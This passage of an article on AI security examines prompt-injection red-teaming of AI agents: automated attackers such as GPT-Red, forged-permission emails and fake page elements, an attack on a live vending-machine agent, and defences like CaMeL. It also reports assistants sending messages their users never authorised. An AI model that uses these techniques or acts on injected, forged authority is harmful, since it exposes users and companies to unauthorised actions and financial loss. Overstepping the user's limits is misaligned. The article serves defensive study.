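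This is strong evidence that GPT-Red writes better injections than a typical participant. It is weaker evidence about how GPT-Red compares with people as a group, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 13%. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the participants together beat an automated search, though that search used a model without GPT-Red's training, and hundreds of people together get many more attempts at each scenario.

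In both comparisons, the organisers had already chosen the scenario, the insertion point and the goal, and making those choices is much of a human attacker's work. Wallace and colleagues therefore don't claim that GPT-Red is generally better than people, who may think of other classes of attack.

Dheekonda thinks skilled people still do better than his agent at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, new combinations of exploits, and attack surfaces with little history. Nobody has formally compared the agent with experts, so this is only his impression, but he has no commercial reason to understate what his product can do.

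It may also be getting harder to find such people. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, opened a new one in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now able and willing to attack frontier models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Experts' time is probably best spent deciding what to attack and where, since agents do that least well, while agents work through the variations.

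### Attacks outside the test

Participants in the competition could see the conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to cause, advantages a stranger usually wouldn't have. But they could change only one piece of outside content and had only one turn to influence the model. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, so they don't show how the models would handle an attacker who builds up trust over several emails. GPT-Red has a similar gap, since Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on multi-turn attacks, images and jailbreaks.

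*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that forge the data an agent relies on, without needing a hostile instruction. In one demonstration, a user asked Claude in Chrome, a browser agent, to summarise the customer reviews on a web page. One review contained text that the agent mistook for a "Read More" button. The text included a forged identifier that belonged to the page's real "Buy Now" button, so the agent clicked "Buy Now" when it tried to read more. An attacker agent that only looks for more persuasive instructions would be unlikely to find this attack.

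In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary, so it should not have sent anything. Each hostile email falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message in response to only 0.67% of these emails, which looks close to a clean result.

They then had another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the emails in response to the target's behaviour. It had three separate runs of up to 15 emails for each of 150 scenarios, and it succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission and place it in the quoted part of an email thread. The target believed the permission came from the user.

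The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates of 63.3% on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacker had the advantage of reading the target's system prompt, and most of the harm was probably mild, since any unauthorised email counted as a success. Even so, the original 0.67% was a badly misleading measure of how well the assistant respected its user's limits.

An assistant can also overstep without any attacker, and a test that checks only for hostile text would miss this. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email contained two requests. The user had authorised the assistant to handle one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, such as confirming a deal with a supplier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unauthorised message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added a sentence saying that messages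 to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

### From a simulation to the real system

GPT-Red's attack on the office vending machine shows that a weakness found in a simulation can exist in the real system. An AI agent built by the start-up Andon Labs runs the machine, talking to customers on Slack, tracking stock, setting prices and ordering products. GPT-Red practised on a close copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls, and then sent its attack to the live agent.

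Besides the price cut and the cancelled order, the attack got the live agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and in July 2026 it said that new safeguards were being tested.

The attack could carry over to the live agent as long as the copy shared the weaknesses that GPT-Red used. Relying on a clean result would have required a much closer copy, because the live agent could still have been vulnerable through a tool, a permission or an old message that the copy lacked.

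### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, then tested the model in several ways. When GPT-Red attacked it in the competition's scenarios, which OpenAI had kept out of training, the ASR was below 4%. But the model did much less well on harder tests:

- **Stronger attacks.** Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
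- **New tasks.** They kept one dataset from each area, such as web search, out of training.
- **A new area.** They kept agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs commands, out of training altogether.

GPT-5.6 withstood between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Wallace and colleagues selected attacks that had worked before, so the results don't imply that up to half of real attacks would succeed. They show that the model's resistance to GPT-Red in one exercise was a poor predictor of its resistance elsewhere.

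The ASR below 4% may also underestimate what a different attacker could do. The test scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but the attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks had been used to train it. GPT-5.6 may have partly learned to recognise patterns specific to those attacks. A fairer test would use an attacker that was not used in the training.

OpenAI has since tested for jailbreaks with attackers it had not used in training. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one such attacker produced half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests. The multi-turn attackers were also new to the model and adapted to its answers.

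The system card gives the defence an average per-query success rate of 99.79% against indirect injections, up from 96.23%. The older figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21% between the two models, a factor of about 18.

If the 0.21% success rate per query applied to every email sent to the company assistant, 300 independent emails would have a 47% chance of at least one success, and would all fail the other 53% of the time. The real risk could be higher or lower, depending on whether the failures are concentrated in a few scenarios and whether the attacker learns from them.

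### How long a clean result lasts

The test results may no longer hold if the company changes the model, edits the system prompt or connects a new tool. Each new source the assistant reads gives attackers another possible place to insert an attack, and each new tool can cause another kind of harm.

The result can also go out of date even if the assistant doesn't change. Panfilov and colleagues' formula gives an attack success rate of 5% against a target that scores 85% when the best attacker scores 62%, and 31% when the best attacker also scores 85%. They recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out, because anyone can use that model to attack.

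In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it will run automated red teaming continuously during deployment. It also reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, develops mitigations and retests. Few companies could do this on OpenAI's scale, but a company with a single assistant could replay known attacks after small changes and search for new attacks only after larger ones, such as a new model.

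### Whether injection can ever be removed

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no amount of testing or training will make a fully autonomous assistant completely safe from injection. They start from *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether sharing information is right depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions for sharing it. They apply the same test to an assistant's actions.

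Suppose an email asks the assistant to arrange a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should arrange the refund if the approval is real, but not if an attacker invented it. The words can be identical in both cases, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrasing can't tell them apart.

Their formal proof compares two such situations. The assistant has checked everything it can, and what it sees is the same in both. Whatever rule it follows, it must therefore act with the same probability *q* in each:

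- When the email is an attack, the assistant carries it out with probability *q*.
- When the email is genuine, the assistant wrongly blocks it with probability 1 − *q*.

The two error rates always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. For example, an assistant that never acts is safe from this attack but useless for genuine refunds.

The proof applies only when the assistant can't distinguish the two situations, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show such pairs will always exist. The company could tell the situations apart by requiring a cryptographic signature, looking up the approval in its own records or asking the employee. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones.

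The argument is convincing for an assistant that has to act alone on claims it can't check. The company partly controls how often that happens. Accounts departments receive the same sort of email, and many respond by phoning the person who supposedly gave the approval. This slows some genuine payments, which is the trade-off the proof predicts.

A clean result should come with a test of how the assistant handles genuine requests, because an assistant can avoid every attack by refusing to do anything. A model trained to resist injection can also exceed its task more often than the original model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of it trained this way. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email claimed that a reply was permitted, Llama sent one 54.0% of the time and SecAlign 88.2%. Training against familiar injections had apparently not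 taught the model to respect the limits of its task.

### Limiting what injected text can do

CaMeL, the defence that did best in Ma and colleagues' tests, doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* as a break from two and a half years of very little progress. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how CaMeL divides the work between two models.

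Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the sales report to the address in Anna's latest email. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address, fetches the report and sends it. The second model reads the email and returns the address, but has no tools. An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the program contains no such step.

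The email can still supply the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. If the policy allows only colleagues to read the sales report, CaMeL won't send it to a stranger's address.

The policy checks are essential. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the assistant completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

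Without the checks, two attacks on the same task also got past the separation of the two models. The user had told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the first model wrote a program that did whatever the file asked for. CaMeL's original evaluation had a similar failure, in which the user asked for a payment according to a document. CaMeL's developers consider such cases outside its threat model. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that three other systems had trouble with the same few cases, and suggests that these cases mark a general limit of this kind of defence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument covers them, because the user has given an outside text authority that the software can't verify.

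Restrictions can also suit the assistant's work poorly. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that act through a command line, where a single command can do almost anything. A simplified version of CaMeL left the ASR about the same, while Progent, which limits the agent's privileges, reduced useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, so they may not hold for the original designs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) deals with another difficulty, injections that pass between agents, for instance through a shared database. The paper predicts that CaMeL will interfere less with ordinary work as models get better at planning and writing code.

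Agents that search for better wording aren't much use for testing these designs. When *AutoPI* replayed its injections against three other system-level defences, at most 8.3% of them worked again. Damianakis and Psounis left CaMeL out because it resists injected text by design, so rewriting the text can't test it.

If a wording search finds nothing against CaMeL, the company has learned almost nothing about whether its policies are right. A better test would assume that the injection worked. The tester would replace the model that reads outside content and return the most damaging values possible, such as a stranger's address or a false account number for the cleaning firm. If the assistant then pays the wrong account, the company needs a stricter policy, such as accepting account numbers only from its own supplier records.
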